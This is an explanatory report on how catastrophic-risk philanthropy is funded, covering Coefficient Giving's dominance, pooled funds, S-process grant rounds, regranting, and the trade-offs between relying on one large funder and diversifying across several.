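# Pooled funds, regranting and donor diversification in catastrophic-risk philanthropy

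## Who pays for work on catastrophic risk, and what dependence on one funder means

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving that aims to reduce the chance of disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of human control over AI. The money pays for research groups, policy institutes, training programmes and the early development of protective technology, and most of the recipients are nonprofits. Much of it comes from a handful of very rich people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide by far the largest share, mainly through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Other donors and grantmakers have set up pooled funds, shared grant rounds and regranting programmes, partly so that projects Coefficient turns down or stops funding can seek money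 elsewhere.

A funder is the person or institution whose money is given away. A vehicle is any arrangement that carries the money to grantees, such as a foundation, a fund or a grant round. Most of the money Coefficient grants belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, and the people who pick the grants work for a separate organisation, although people in the field usually call Coefficient a funder and grantees experience it as one.

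### Few customers and little government money

Work on catastrophic risk is hard to sell. If a group finds a way to detect a new pathogen a month earlier, everyone gains a little, but nobody in particular has a reason to pay. When it took its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that companies at the frontier of AI and biotechnology are rewarded immediately for moving fast, while the risks are distant and fall mostly on other people. It argued that governments also underfund the work, because even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit of the research it funds. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that several governments now have AI safety institutes but that the institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

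The accounts of at least one grantee support all this, though a large donor organisation has an obvious interest in believing it. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works against engineered pandemics. Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a summary of the group's finances, puts its 2024 revenue at $7.3m, with 93% from contributions, 4% from services and nothing from government grants. SecureBio also tests how much an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus. According to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, from January 2024, six months of those tests cost about $700,000, and the group could pay for them from its core funds only until March or April of that year.

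Two years later the position was better. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reported a multi-year grant from Coefficient, licences to several leading AI companies, a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a part in a contract for the EU's AI Office. Customers do exist, then, but there are very few, and some are the companies whose models SecureBio examines, so income from them may not leave the group any freer than a grant does.

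Government money also has drawbacks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16m over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity think tank, partly because relying on US government grants and contracts had limited the centre's independence and kept its senior staff busy fundraising. About $1.5m a year of the grant would let staff leave projects they thought less important. Open Philanthropy expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3m to about $8m. The grant averaged $5.3m a year, so an effort to make the centre more independent would leave it relying on a single donor for roughly two thirds of its budget.

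### From Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient grew out of two older organisations, GiveWell and Good Ventures. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011. The two organisations formed a partnership, which they named Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its work on AI and biosecurity began in about 2015, well before either subject attracted much other philanthropy.

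For most of its history, Open Philanthropy operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The staff studied causes, found grantees and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 as part of an attempt to bring in other donors. It had tried this in 2024 with a fund against lead poisoning, to which twelve partners together committed more than $125m. Since the renaming, each of Coefficient's programmes, including AI and biosecurity, has been a fund that other donors can join, and Coefficient is looking for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

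Coefficient Giving directed over $1bn in 2025, and over $200m of that, about a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The outside share was probably smaller for catastrophic risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300m on the organisation's advice, mostly to global health.

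Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety and biosecurity has grown very quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $168m for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, $351m in 2025, and a likely total of more than $1bn for 2026. Biosecurity funding is much smaller but has risen at a similar pace, from $30m in 2024 to $65m in 2025 and more than $150m in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It pays for things like affordable respirators for essential workers, sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, and far-UVC light, which disinfects the air in shared rooms (Coefficient Giving, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*). These totals are commitments, some of which run for several years, so they are a poor guide to what grantees spend in a given year. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks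 the progress of AI, has a $68m renewal that covers three years.

### Who else gives

Manifund, itself a grantmaking platform, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. The table gives the figures from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November, in millions of US dollars.

| Vehicle | Whose money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | about 1,000 |
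| OpenAI Foundation | Its own stake in the AI company OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises, and donors to its funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Well over a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; in 2026 also Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
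| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller contributors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving, among others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | Donors to projects and to regrantors | 6 | 8 |
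| Transformative AI Fund (Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026) | Donations from the public | 1.2 | 4 |

Manifund acknowledges that many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants. The quality of the figures also varies widely. Coefficient's $409m is the sum of two public grant lists, one for AI and one for broader catastrophic-risk opportunities, which is why it differs from the $351m in Coefficient's own account. It leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published. Longview's $200m was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250m is an estimate, and by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising.

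Taken at face value, the rows add up to about $566m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, and Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, though I would not rely on either percentage.

Even so, Coefficient is still four times the size of the next-largest entry in 2026, so the effective number of funders, which gives small funders little weight, is far below thirteen.

The table covers only AI safety. For biosecurity, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* gives a rough estimate from 2024, produced under contract to Open Philanthropy in no more than 40 hours and with many warnings about uncertainty. It puts all biosecurity philanthropy at about $1bn a year, with the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation as the largest funders. Most of that money goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens. Of the small part that specifically targets catastrophic pandemics, the author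 guessed that more than 80% came from funders in effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy the main one. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

Figures for individual groups are consistent with that guess. 1Day Sooner, which campaigns on medical trials and pandemic preparedness, has received about 40% of its funding to date from Open Philanthropy, which it calls its "anchor donor". Open Philanthropy's *Blueprint Biosecurity General Support* records a $900,000 grant in 2024 to Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops technology against pandemics. The grant equalled about half of the group's revenue that year, which Lucidodata gives as $1.8m. SecureBio's share is less certain because its grant covers several years. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* grant page shows $4m over three years, awarded in November 2024. If SecureBio booked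 the whole sum at once, it was 55% of the group's 2024 revenue. If SecureBio spread the sum evenly, a year's instalment was about 18%.

Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in philanthropic assets. Berger estimated that if the owners spent a tenth of it each year, they would give around $40bn a year to all causes. No one knows how much will go to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient, so some of the new money may well go through it, and the same staff would then decide how to distribute that money.

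### The vehicles

Six arrangements come up again and again, and several organisations in the table use more than one of them.

- A pooled fund takes money from several donors and lets one team decide the grants.
- A shared grant round lets several funders draw on one set of applications and assessments. The best-known version is the S-process, built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which evaluators state how much each project is worth at each level of funding and funders choose which evaluators to follow.
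- Regranting gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget from which each makes grants on their own judgement.
- A speculation grant is a quick grant that one person makes from a set budget between S-process rounds; if the next round funds the project, the money goes back into that budget.
- A matching pledge is a funder's promise to add money in a set ratio to what a grantee raises elsewhere, up to a limit.
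- A donor adviser recommends grants to rich donors, who pay the grantees themselves.

### Three kinds of dependence

When people worry that a group depends on Coefficient, they may have quite different things in mind.

The most obvious form of dependence is reliance on one source of money. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost much of their fortune, or turned to other causes, every group that relies on their money would be affected, whoever had chosen the grant. Some of that money reaches groups through other funders. In its 2026 Main Round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13m, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10m and Moskovitz $29.03m. Nearly half of the round's money therefore comes from the same fortune that funds Coefficient, so a group with a grant from each may have less diverse funding than it appears to.

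Grantees can also depend on one organisation's judgement. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient's *Emily Oehlsen* profile shows one executive in charge of both AI and biosecurity. When opinion inside the organisation changes, its giving changes too, even if the fortune behind it has not. Early in 2025 the technical AI safety team concluded that the field was now held back by a shortage of money and people rather than of promising research directions. The team's giving rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. This helped grantees, but the team would have had just as much power over them if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

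In his annual letter, Berger warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He also writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and backs a range of approaches. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, so there is presumably room for disagreement. But they share leaders and a budget, and if Coefficient as a whole finds an applicant's approach unconvincing, there is no separate funder within it for the applicant to turn to.

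Grantees that depend on one funder are also exposed to its reputation and political constraints. They can inherit the funder's labels. InfluenceWatch, which profiles organisations active in American politics, describes Coefficient as "left-of-center", which could make it harder for a grantee to get a hearing from conservative legislators. Coefficient's links with effective altruism have also made it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overblown, and Berger told Smith that the movement's name carries a lot of baggage. A funder's worries about its own standing can also cost a grantee money directly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, and its funders declined to pay the remainder.

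A funding vehicle can ease one of these problems without easing the others. Coefficient's multi-donor funds bring in more sources of money, but the same staff choose the grants, which still carry Coefficient's name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does roughly the reverse. Twelve part-time evaluators worked on its 2026 round, so an applicant whom Coefficient's staff had rejected got a new assessment, though the money was partly Moskovitz's. The withdrawn grant shows that the funders' own limits still applied. BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, took over Coefficient's grants for career changers in September 2026, so those applicants now have different evaluators, but some of the money still comes from Coefficient through a grant supporting the work.

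Coefficient has also tried to deal with reputation on its own. By default, it donates its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that the AI policy work it funds would affect. This may make its grantees easier to trust, but it doesn't help a group that needs a second source of money or a second opinion.

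On paper, the Astralis Foundation does more than most funders to avoid financial dependence and political ties. No single donor dominates its pool, and it refuses money from governments, major AI companies and their employees, and political parties active in AI policy. However, one team picks the grants, and it does not take unsolicited funding requests.

Diversifying funding adds work, because more people evaluate the same proposals and grantees have more applications to write and more donors' priorities to reconcile. 1Day Sooner, for example, wants to keep Open Philanthropy's share of its funding at about 40%, which leaves it to raise the other 60% elsewhere. The field as a whole has to weigh the resilience that pooled funds, shared rounds and regranting provide against the speed and focus it loses.

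## The case for one large funder with expert staff

Spreading money across more funders means giving up some things that a single large funder does well. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a 2026 essay, largely lists those things. It compares two ways for a rich donor to give. In the first, the donor gives a chosen foundation or adviser money and a general direction, then leaves the details to the staff unless they seem to be going badly wrong. In the second, the S-process, the donor chooses among competing evaluators.

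The author has not decided which is better. The author has some experience with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, blames its problems mostly on poor execution, and is "tentatively excited" about a new S-process system, Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Habryka also built the original S-process, as he recounts in Chen and Habryka's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He commented on a draft of the essay, and the author included several of his replies. Habryka knows the subject well, but he also runs a competitor to the foundations he criticises.

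### What permanent staff can do

A foundation can make arrangements that don't fit a normal grant round, and it can make a grant conditional on the grantee promising to do, or not to do, particular things. Evaluators in an S-process can tell an organisation what they would like it to change, but the organisation has little reason to listen because it can't tell whether those evaluators will have money to allocate next year.

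Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, announced in July 2026, is $160m for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on keeping advanced AI aligned with human interests. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is a base grant, and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions are fairly mild, affecting how fast Resolution grows more than what it works on. The base grant is about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round and the expected first round of Lightcone Commons combined, and Coefficient settled the whole grant in one six-week negotiation.

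Grants of this size are new even for Coefficient Giving, which reports that most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20m date from 2026. They also make grantees very dependent on one funder. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums from a mix of sources only once its research has had some success.

A foundation can also make one person responsible for each grantee. That person follows the organisation's work, gives advice and explains what the funder is thinking, so colleagues don't have to repeat the effort. In an S-process, by contrast, each evaluator has to assess every organisation they might want to support. Close contact can change what a grantee asks for. Coefficient's staff encouraged Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, to propose a bigger plan, and two of them then recommended more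 than $70m for it over two years.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined Coefficient Giving in 2019 and runs its biosecurity work, has taken on the whole problem. Coefficient's annual letter describes his four-part plan for avoiding an engineered catastrophe: protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that are harder to contaminate, detection that works for any pathogen, and medical treatments that scientists can develop quickly. The parts depend on each other; early detection, for example, is worth much less if nobody has stockpiled respirators. Someone who evaluates grants for three months and then returns to another job can fund good projects in any of these areas, but can't easily make sure that all four parts get built.

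Permanent staff should also remember more. The author claims that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has no institutional knowledge because it assembles a new group of evaluators each year. A commenter called this an overstatement because three to six of the six to twelve evaluators have typically served before, and paid staff and 30 to 40 speculation grantors stay on between rounds. Habryka thinks an S-process could do "much better" than Coefficient at this, though he concedes that the idea is "pretty unproven".

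Coefficient loses institutional memory too. In 2025 it brought in an almost entirely new leadership team, and three of its longest-serving AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left. A foundation still has its files and some staff who remember the earlier grants, but its advantage in memory over the S-process is smaller than the essay suggests.

Continuity matters most to grantees when they are planning ahead. Permanent staff can make pledges, or at least tell a grantee roughly what to expect, because their authority doesn't depend on whether the donor likes their recommendations next year. They can also stay with a project as it grows. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first full cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts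 a year of around 100 people each. Berger chose this example to illustrate Coefficient's successes, so it doesn't show how often such early grants fail.

### Privacy and biological risk

The essay also notes that a foundation can fund projects and reason about them in private. This spares people embarrassment and lets a funder discuss an organisation's weaknesses frankly. In biosecurity, privacy can also be a safety measure, because a grant application can itself spread dangerous information.

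A team that wants money to defend against a new way of making a virus spread more easily has to show that the work is needed. That means explaining how the method works, why existing defences would fail and why an attacker might manage it. A careful evaluator has little reason to fund the work without these details, but including them makes the application useful to an attacker, and every extra reader could leak it or lose a laptop. A hostile reader could even learn from a published list of grants which weaknesses the experts worry about most.

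This mattered for the mirror-bacteria work that Snyder-Beattie has supported. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Before a group of scientists warned the public about them in December 2024, anyone applying for money to study the danger would have had to explain it to each person assessing the proposal. Secrecy could only be temporary, because biologists need to know about the danger to avoid building such organisms.

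Coefficient can keep the number of readers very small, because two people can usually approve a grant and a conversation can replace a written application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 process involved twelve evaluators and about 40 speculation grantors, and according to Manifund the fund also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Most of these people presumably never see most applications. A shared round could restrict access to the sensitive ones, but that would remove some of the independent scrutiny that is the main reason for having a shared round.

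Privacy also makes a funder harder to check. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient's public grants database still lacked the Resolution grant, the Redwood grant and a $10m grant for an institute encouraging mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient had announced all three elsewhere, but anyone relying on the database would have missed about $240m in grants. Outsiders can't tell whether a grant is missing because publishing it would be dangerous, because it would be awkward, or because the database is out of date.

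More tentatively, the author suggests that a single funder may avoid the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each decide to go ahead with something, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent. The project has a 10% chance of getting money if there is one funder and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) if there are five, because one mistaken approval is enough.

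The same arithmetic favours having several funders when the project is a good one. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, five independent funders would all reject it only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Real funders talk to each other and read the same evidence, which weakens both effects. Still, concentration seems much easier to defend for risky work with pathogens than for a new respirator design, where the worst likely outcome of a bad grant is wasted money.

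### Deciding that a project should exist

One commenter on the essay added that a foundation can decide it wants a particular project to exist, look for people who could run it, and offer to pay them. Temporary evaluators can't do this, because they have no authority to commit anyone's money in advance.

Another commenter has tried to do this without a foundation in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. Each grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months, of background reading, searching and networking, and this work can be wasted if no funder has agreed to a budget beforehand. The comments also mention the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by recruiting people and building institutions as well as making grants.

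Berger similarly writes that some of Coefficient's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation themselves. This takes far more work per dollar at first, and it leaves a small staff less time for existing grantees.

Project Tailwind is Coefficient's attempt to do this on a larger scale. Launched in September 2026, it is a call for people to start AI safety organisations, and it comes with a list of projects Coefficient wants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* says there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The amounts, from Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are as follows:

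| Step | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | Developing the idea and building a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | Launching and expanding the organisation | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20m to over $200m | Large new organisations, or growth of proven ones | Not stated |

Founders can apply for the next step as soon as the work is going well, perhaps after three months. Coefficient hasn't promised anyone the larger sums, but a founder with $200,000 knows that the same funder could later provide a thousand times as much. No evaluator in a shared round can offer that prospect. However, Tailwind is only for catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to them, so someone who wants to start a company making respirators would need another funder.

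A commenter pointed out that speculation grantors and regrantors can also seek out projects. Another replied that they don't have enough money, especially for biology, where grants tend to be hundreds of thousands of dollars. Speculation grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, so one biology project could use up most of a grantor's budget.

A rich donor can also act alongside an S-process. Tallinn, for example, decided that leading AI companies should inspect each other's security, and has put at least $5m towards a prize for getting them to do it. But other people still have to organise the work and cover its costs until they win the prize.

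### When the donor and the staff disagree

Nearly all of these advantages depend on the staff being able to speak for the donor, which Open Philanthropy's staff could not always do. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It explained that it had taken on too many areas, each of which took its leaders' time and energy. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, which limited how much of that work it could delegate. According to the announcement, Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

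Good Ventures did not list the areas. A staff member's account in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* names farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding for those areas had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research group. Berger's *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* adds that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could matter morally, and that Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* also mentions AI governance groups willing to work with the political right, and community building among rationalists, whose movement is concerned with clear reasoning and produced much of the early work on AI risk.

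These were small parts of the budget, but they undermine the claim that a foundation is predictable. Berger apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" and called reliance on one funder "a structural risk", above all for catastrophic risks. He also warned that staff would now set a higher bar for grants likely to need much of Good Ventures' attention. A grantee could therefore be rejected despite a strong application and an enthusiastic grantmaker.

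In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. The change would have come too late for any organisation that had closed in the meantime.

In an exchange under Berger's post, Moskovitz explained that each new area used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and added to his stress. Money was not his main constraint, and he didn't want to keep answering for work he wasn't convinced by. He had once suggested giving an endowment to an independent regrantor, so that someone else would be responsible for its choices. Open Philanthropy's staff told him that critics would blame him anyway, and he came to agree. He wrote that people in San Francisco still blame him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because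 of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. He hoped that more funders would share these burdens as well as the financial ones.

He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. He had first tried to deal with problem grants individually, but found that he could not predict a grant's outcome well enough from his initial impression.

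Habryka argues that a donor might end up in this position because a foundation's staff share a reputation, which gives them a reason to protect each other and present a united front to the person whose money they spend. In an S-process, evaluators with different worldviews criticise each other's assessments in front of the funder. The essay's author wasn't fully persuaded, because evaluators also want to please funders, and may want to more than foundation staff do, since they are openly competing for money. Competing, or making a recommendation easy for a donor to follow, also takes time away from finding good projects. Habryka replied that foundations waste plenty of effort on internal procedure, which the author accepted.

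Moskovitz's comments fit Habryka's account but don't confirm it. They show that he had trouble judging his staff's work from outside, which could happen even if the staff were completely candid. Habryka also has a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his organisation. He told Moskovitz he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were bad for the world.

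The author does agree with him that bureaucracies tend to become cautious and settle on one viewpoint. Berger agrees to some extent, warning in his annual letter that growth and work with more donors will tempt Coefficient to avoid risk. In September 2026 he told Smith that backing ideas most people find strange is a natural role for philanthropy. Good Ventures' exits show that this is hard for a donor whose name is attached to everything it funds.

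A dominant funder can also make it harder for alternatives to get started. Habryka says that people at and around Open Philanthropy discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn, the donor these programmes already served, to pay for them. Moskovitz didn't dispute Habryka's account, said he was sorry if staff had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Moskovitz has since put some of his own money into S-process rounds, though his $29m in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is only about 3% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety this year.

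### How Coefficient tries to limit the danger

Coefficient's main remedy is to find more donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025, and in October 2026 it hired Joe Huston to lead the team and expand its advice to major philanthropists. Its $250,000 threshold is also lower than in 2024, when Berger was offering advice to philanthropists who wanted to give more than $1m a year to new causes. Finding more donors addresses the problem that Good Ventures' exits exposed, because staff can take projects they believe in to someone else when Moskovitz and Tuna don't want to support them. Berger expects staff to be able to fund the most promising opportunities whether or not they suit Good Ventures.

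The review of AI safety funders suggests an easier step. Coefficient could publish a list of projects that its staff favour but Moskovitz won't fund, so that other donors could fund them. That would give up some of the privacy that makes a foundation useful, and some applicants might not want it publicly known that the field's largest donor had turned them down.

To deal with conflicts of interest, Coefficient Giving's policy is that shares from its investments go to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, the charity says Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments before the end of 2027. Coefficient could still benefit indirectly, because it already supports the charity and gave it $212m for bed nets in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the shares did very well, the charity would need less from Coefficient, which could spend the difference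 elsewhere, but this is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares.

Seeking donors could bring back the conflict that the share policy is meant to prevent. The policy covers Coefficient's investments, not its donors' holdings, and many of the richest potential donors made their money at Anthropic or OpenAI. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. That will be harder to maintain if a large part of its AI policy budget comes from people who still hold shares in one of them.

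## The case for pooled funds run by specialists

Most of a foundation's advantages come from its permanent staff, and donors without a foundation can share a staff by giving through a pooled fund. The fund's team can follow a subject for years, learn whose judgement to trust and stay with a grantee as its work develops. Carl Robichaud, for example, leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser that also runs several pooled funds. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, he previously led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. A pooled fund lets someone with a few hundred dollars to give benefit from experience they could never afford to hire.

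### From a gift to a grant

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, shows how a pooled fund can combine small gifts into larger grants. Anyone could contribute, and the fund supported work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to Longview Philanthropy, 2,171 donors gave it $1.5m in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The fund made six grants that year. If these used the whole $1.5m, the average grant was about $250,000 and drew on gifts from around 360 people.

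Once donors have given to a pooled fund, they have no further work to do. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* explains that staff compile a long list of projects from their own research and their network of experts, then investigate the most promising in two stages. They first work out what they need to know: what the grant's biggest effects would be, how competent the key people are, how the work might fail or do harm, and what would happen if Longview didn't recommend the money. They then answer those questions, settle the budget and write down predictions. Longview recommends a project only if at least two members of the team think it exceptional.

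Longview's own grantmakers decide on grants from its funds. When Longview advises a rich donor, it sends a written report that includes the best case against the grant, and the donor decides. Before payment, staff check the grantee's governance and legal registration and ask about any big changes ahead. The grantee signs a receipt and agrees to answer later questions. Staff then check in regularly, compare results with what they expected and ask whether they would make the same grant again. If the grantee wants a renewal, staff start a new investigation.

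Donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund could read a public annual report. Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, and says this lets those funds support riskier or confidential projects.

An outside review by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more and recommends where, gives some idea of how closely Longview follows this process. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) covers the fund and some of Longview's other grants. Townsend was impressed, especially by the size of Longview's network. For one of the fund's grants, which another funder had referred to Longview, staff consulted two independent experts and made later payments depend on how the first year went. Townsend found no important gaps in the reasoning but had to take most of the technical premises on trust. Public information showed that the recipient of an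 older Longview grant, made outside the fund, had done at least as well as Longview had forecast.

Other investigations were less thorough. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when renewing a grant. At least one file barely explained the size of the grant. Longview also ranked the projects available and funded the best ones, rather than holding them to a fixed standard. Townsend concluded that this was probably reasonable for a team that makes few grants and can keep them all in mind.

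This review was friendly and quick. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and written its public grant reports, which left out the case against each grant. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and discussion. Townsend acknowledges all of this. According to the report, Giving What We Can aimed to evaluate the comparable fund at Founders Pledge in 2024, but it had not done so by autumn 2026.

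### What donors and grantees get

Pooled funds appeal to most donors mainly because specialists do the work of choosing grantees. To choose well among groups working on catastrophic risk, donors would need to know each group's budget and track record, and whether somebody else was about to fund it. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* generally recommends funds over individual charities, and argues that expert grantmakers are especially valuable in this field because it changes quickly and results are hard to measure.

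Pooling also combines gifts that are too small to matter much on their own into grants that can change a group's plans. An organisation can't hire a researcher with $690, and writing a proposal for that amount would waste its time, but $250,000 could pay a small team for a year.

A pool may also suit some very rich donors, because one of fifteen donors to a fund has less to answer for than Moskovitz does. Critics might still blame each donor for the fund's choices.

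A pooled fund can give grantees a second funder with its own view of what is worth doing. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are technology entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their proceeds, made this argument when it launched its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It wrote that some projects need more funding than one donor can provide, and that some grantees would rather have several donors, or want a varied list of supporters because of what it signals to the public.

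Longview Philanthropy looks for similar gaps. When it began advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, it said it would recommend projects that the largest donors were unlikely to fund fully, and projects that could accept money only from certain donors, such as those in a particular country. It claimed that gifts to fill these gaps could be several times as valuable as money from existing donors. Longview was advertising a service, so that estimate deserves some scepticism, but the gaps are real. By the end of 2025, for example, Longview was offering large donors a private Digital Sentience Fund for research on digital minds, a subject Good Ventures had not planned to fund in 2024.

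One commenter on Longview's description of its funds endorsed its AI fund but not this one, fearing that it would attract people to questions about whether today's AI systems are conscious. The commenter thought the important question was what kinds of minds people will create in enormous numbers in the far future. The fund's manager shared that long-term goal but thought broader research and recruiting were among the best ways to reach it. A donor who agrees with the commenter can't redirect the fund's grants but can give to a different fund.

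Some grantees already combine funders in this way. The first two backers of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, covered its basic costs for five years, according to CFG's *our funding*. Other funders, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, pay for particular programmes. Losing one of these would hurt, but it wouldn't force CFG to close.

### How the funds differ

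In each fund below, one team distributes money from many donors. The funds differ a great deal in what they support and how much they tell the public. The figures come from the funds themselves, except those for Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which come from Manifund.

| Fund | Subject | Who can give | Who decides | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund (Longview) | Advanced AI | Donors of more than $100,000 | Longview's AI team | 18 organisations in its first nine months |
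| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund (Longview) | Nuclear war | Large donors, and the public through Giving What We Can | Four nuclear specialists | More than 50 |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (Founders Pledge) | All catastrophic risks | Anyone | A small research team | 10 in 2025, worth $1.68m |
| Astralis Foundation | AI safety, mainly in Asia and Europe | Donors who meet its gift policy | A staff of 12 | More than $30m to more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months |
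| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Urgent gaps in AI safety | By personal contact | One manager | More than 150 since September 2023 |
| Risks and Resilience Fund (Giving What We Can) | All catastrophic risks | Anyone | Giving What We Can's researchers | Mostly to two other funds |

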